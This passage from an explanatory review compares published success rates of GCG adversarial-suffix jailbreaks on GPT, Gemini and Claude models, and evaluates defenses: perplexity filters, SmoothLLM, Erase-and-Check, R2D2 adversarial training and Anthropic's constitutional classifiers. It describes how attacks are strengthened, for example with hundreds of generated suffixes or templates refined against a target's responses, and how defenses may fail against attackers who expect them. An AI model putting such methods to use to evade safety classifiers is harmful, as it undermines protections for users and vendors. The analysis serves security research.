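| B | Yang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Llama 2 | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 6.7% |
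| B | Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | Llama 2 | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 43.3% |
| B | Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Llama 2 | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 44.8% |

Several snapshots were tested more than once, which roughly shows how much the success rate depends on the test. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had a success rate of 45.6% in one study and 6% in another. For the January 2024 version, the rates were 12%, 43.3% and 57.3%. If the snapshots were fixed, these differences must come from the suffixes, requests, judges and other test settings. The differences are larger than any change between successive versions of GPT-3.5 within a single study, so we can learn very little about the vendor's progress by comparing an early paper with a later one.

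Liao and Sun probably got such low rates partly because they counted successes strictly. They combined a list of refusal phrases with three models that judged harmfulness, then manually checked the responses flagged as harmful. They also tested only 50 requests, so 6% means three successes and 12% means six. Each rate also depends on a single suffix, which may have been an unlucky choice.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. Liao and Sun had more success on the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 than on the June 2023 version, and the gap was wider when they tried many suffixes per request. Mazeika and colleagues found a smaller rise in success rate between the June and November versions. Both studies suggest that GPT-3.5 did not become steadily harder to attack. Liao and Sun speculate that OpenAI gave up some safety for better capabilities.

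GPT-4 may well have become more resistant. In the original experiment, a single suffix worked on about 30% of requests to the March 2023 version, and all later rates are 21% or lower. Much of that drop was already present in the June version, which OpenAI released before the attack was public. A fix for the published suffixes therefore can't explain that part of the drop, unless OpenAI added an unannounced filter around the model. General safety training between March and June is a more likely explanation, since AIM's success rate on GPT-4 also fell sharply over those months. The rest of the difference could come from the harder tests.

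The most recent row for a Google model has a surprisingly high success rate of 44.8%. Xiao and colleagues reached it on a closed model from 2025 with suffixes optimized on a small open model from 2023. In the text they call the closed model Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which was the cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family, but their results table lists Gemini-2.5-flash, so it is not certain which one they attacked. Their main results also include no rate for plain requests. Gemini Pro answered 11.5% of plain requests in the 2024 study, so some of the 44.8% may not be due to the suffixes.

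### Stronger attacks

The highest rates reported after 2023 come from improved methods or from many attempts at each request. Liao and Sun did both. They noticed that GCG passes over many working suffixes during a search, because it keeps only the one with the lowest loss. They collected suffixes that had worked and trained a language model to write new ones for any request. A request counted as a success if any of the suffixes worked on it:

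| Suffixes tried on each request | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from GCG | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| 140 from the same GCG search | 28% | 56% | 2% |
| 200 from the trained generator | 74% | 92% | 6% |
| 400 from the trained generator | 80% | 98% | 12% |

The success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 12% to 98% because the suffixes came from a better source and the attacker had up to 400 tries. Every number in that column comes from the same snapshot, so the model itself didn't change. An attacker with an API account could make that many tries, but a vendor could easily notice hundreds of messages containing gibberish. On GPT-4, even 400 tries worked on only six of the 50 requests.

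Yang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues improved the search but still tested one adversarial string at a time. Yang's group loosened the requirement that the model begin with an exact opening. Xiao's group replaced one long search with several short ones, continued only the most promising, and paid more attention to the requests that were hardest to jailbreak. Their version used the same total number of steps as ordinary GCG. Each rate is an average over three runs with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the surrogate:

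| Target | Tested by | GCG | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | Yang and colleagues | 57.3% | 80.2% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | Xiao and colleagues | 43.3% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Yang and colleagues | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Xiao and colleagues | 44.8% | 56.7% |

These results are recent, but the GPT-3.5 snapshot dates from January 2024. The 2026 rate of 80.5% therefore shows that attacks on an old model have improved. It doesn't measure how well the attacks worked on the models OpenAI was selling in 2026.

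The improved methods are also hard to rank. Xiao's group tested Yang's method on the same GPT-3.5 snapshot and got 63.2%, where Yang's group had reported 80.2%. The two groups used the same surrogate and judge but different search settings. On GPT-4 Turbo, Yang's method did slightly worse than the ordinary GCG suffixes of Mazeika and colleagues, which worked on 21.0% of requests. Those suffixes were optimized on four surrogates instead of one, which may have mattered more than the change in method.

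A low success rate for GCG can also make a model look safer than it is. On the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, GCG suffixes transferred from Vicuna worked on 4% of the *JailbreakBench* requests, while a different attack worked on 78%. The second attack combined a carefully written template with a suffix found by random changes, and the attackers adjusted it using the target's responses.

### Perplexity filters

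A vendor can block gibberish suffixes without retraining the chatbot, because they look so unlike ordinary text. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a prompt is. If the model gives the prompt's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Predictable text has a low perplexity. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen limit.

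If the five tokens in the request "Write a poem about rain" have probabilities of 1%, 25%, 5%, 40% and 2%, their product is one in a million, and the perplexity is the fifth root of a million, or about 16. Adding a suffix of three unrelated words, each with a probability of one in 10,000, lowers the product for all eight tokens to 10⁻¹⁸ and raises the perplexity to 10^(18/8), or about 178. A filter with a limit of 100 would accept the plain request and reject the one with the suffix. With 20 such words, a more typical length for a GCG suffix, the perplexity would be about 2,750.

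The researchers behind *JailbreakBench* tested a perplexity filter alongside two defenses that alter the prompt. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, randomly changes a tenth of the characters in each, and compares the responses. Few GCG suffixes survive such changes. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the prompt and has a safety classifier examine the shortened versions, in which the harmful request may be easier to recognize. These are the success rates with and without each defense:

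| Attack and target | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Vicuna | 80% | 3% | 4% | 17% |
| GCG on GPT-3.5 | 47% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Requests reworded by a language model, on Vicuna | 69% | 69% | 55% | 0% |
| AIM on Vicuna | 90% | 90% | 73% | 1% |
| Template with random search, on GPT-4 | 78% | 70% | 56% | 10% |

The perplexity filter stopped nearly all the GCG suffixes but let readable jailbreaks through on Vicuna. On GPT-3.5, however, the reworded requests worked 71% of the time without a defense and 17% with the filter, even though they are ordinary prose. *JailbreakBench* does not explain the drop, but GPT-3.5 may have responded differently when the researchers sent the prompts again.

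All of these tests reused jailbreaks developed against undefended models. *JailbreakBench* therefore treats the rates as a lower bound on what an attacker who knew about the defense could achieve. The filter's success against GCG is a good reason to use it, but it may be less effective against attackers who expect it.

Defenses also have drawbacks. A strict perplexity limit can reject harmless but unpredictable prompts, such as a list of part numbers or a message full of typos. In the *JailbreakBench* tests, Vicuna refused 9% of harmless requests on sensitive topics with no defense, and none of the defenses raised that rate substantially at the settings used. Computing time was a bigger problem for some defenses. SmoothLLM runs the chatbot ten times for each message, while a perplexity filter needs only one pass through a model that can be much smaller.

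### Training a model on the attack

Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness that a filter leaves in the chatbot, by attacking the model during training and teaching it to refuse anyway. For language models, the main obstacle is the computing time each attack takes. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a data-center graphics processor to make one GCG suffix for a model with seven billion weights.

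R2D2 reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by keeping a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and improving them a little at a time. In each round, it picks eight prompts from the pool, runs five steps of GCG on them against the current model, and then updates the model. It also resets a fifth of the pool at regular intervals to keep the attacks varied. Training for 500 rounds took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Making eight new suffixes from scratch in every round would have taken about 1,330 processor-hours for the attacks alone.

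The update uses two losses that oppose the attack:

away loss = −log(1 − probability of the agreeable opening)

toward loss = −log(probability of a fixed refusal)

If a suffix makes the model begin with "Sure, here" 82% of the time, the away loss is 1.7. Reducing that probability to 1% lowers the loss to 0.01. The toward loss falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse. A third loss, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

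Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model and similar training but no adversarial prompts. These are the success rates on their standard requests:

| | Zephyr | Trained with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG suffix optimized on the model itself | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| GCG suffixes transferred from Llama 2 and Vicuna | 78.6% | 0.0% |
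| Handwritten jailbreaks | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| Requests reworded by a language model | 70.0% | 57.5% |

Part of this improvement is learning to refuse, since Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers and it complied with most plain requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat is a tougher comparison because it complied with no plain requests, although 34.5% of GCG suffixes optimized directly on it succeeded. R2D2 did much better than Llama-2-7B-Chat on the kind of attack it was trained against.

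The protection was limited, however. Rewording the request in ordinary prose still worked more than half the time. Longer requests that came with background material were also harder to defend against, and GCG worked on 21% of them. A vendor would have to train against many kinds of attack, and new kinds might still work.

R2D2 also seems to have reduced the model's general ability somewhat. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, while Mistral's own chat model scored 6.5. The two models' training differed in more than one way, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

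This evidence does not show that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic used the same approach in 2023. The drop in the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 would be consistent with training on a list of known prompts, a much narrower form of adversarial training that takes much less compute.

### Classifiers around the model

A separate classifier can read the user's message, the chatbot's response or both, and stop the exchange if it finds something harmful. Classifiers that read the response are particularly useful against transferred suffixes. A suffix may stop the chatbot from refusing, but it doesn't make the answer look less harmful, and the response usually doesn't contain the suffix. An attacker who optimized the suffix on Vicuna also hasn't optimized it to fool the classifier.

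Anthropic has published the most detailed results. In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described its *Constitutional Classifiers*, named after a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content that Anthropic calls a constitution. Language models use the list to generate training examples, including examples in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier then learns to screen the input, and another checks the output as the chatbot writes it and can stop a response partway through.

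In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, the success rate was 86% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Earlier, 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But that prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

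Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers made jailbreaks much harder to find, but not impossible. In May, Anthropic began using similar classifiers with Claude Opus 4, mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

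The next version, described by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), used far less compute and refused fewer ordinary requests. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange using the chatbot's internal activations, which the chatbot computes anyway. It passes only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute and reads the user's message and the response together, because some responses look harmless out of context. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as a single classifier that read every exchange in full. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or about 500 requests per million, compared with about 3,800 extra refusals per million from the 2025 version. The researchers reported strong protection after more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it.

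Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover a narrow range of dangerous subjects. Blocking every request in AdvBench would require a much broader definition of harm, which would probably lead a vendor to refuse more harmless requests. The headline rates also combine many kinds of jailbreak, so they can't be compared with the GCG rates from 2023. Still, Anthropic gave far more detail about these results than any vendor gave about its fixes for the original suffixes.

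### Models that no longer exist

Even with dated snapshots, outsiders can seldom tell why a success rate changed. OpenAI could change the weights, the hidden instructions or a filter, and only a change to the weights would require a new snapshot. Meade and colleagues gave this uncertainty as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from their near-zero results on GPT-4.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues noted that Anthropic's API lacked the filter used on its chat website. By early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues were warning that the APIs for Claude and Gemini both included filters that users couldn't remove. Either Anthropic had added one in the meantime or one of the two groups was mistaken. The success rate for the model called "Claude 1" was 37.6% in the first study and 11.0% in the second. This drop isn't good evidence of a new filter's effect, because the first group had tested the smaller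 claude-instant-1 and the two groups used different surrogates, requests and judges.

The surrogates also changed, since both Mazeika and colleagues and *JailbreakBench* used the later version of Vicuna, built on Llama 2. A drop in transfer from Vicuna could therefore mean that the target had become safer, that the new Vicuna was a worse surrogate, or that the two models had become less similar.

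Rerunning the 2023 experiment on the original targets would distinguish between these possibilities, but most of those models are no longer available. Mazeika and colleagues had already left out the March 2023 snapshots because OpenAI did not guarantee their availability past June 2024. OpenAI shut down the March version of GPT-3.5 in September 2024 and later scheduled the March version of GPT-4 for retirement in 2026. Anthropic retired claude-instant-1 in November 2024 and Claude 2 in July 2025. Google has withdrawn PaLM-2.

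*JailbreakBench* archives each prompt with the model's response and the judge's verdict, so researchers can rescore the responses with a stricter judge even after the vendor has retired the model. Rescoring would remove one source of disagreement between studies, but the archive doesn't let researchers test a new suffix on an old chatbot.
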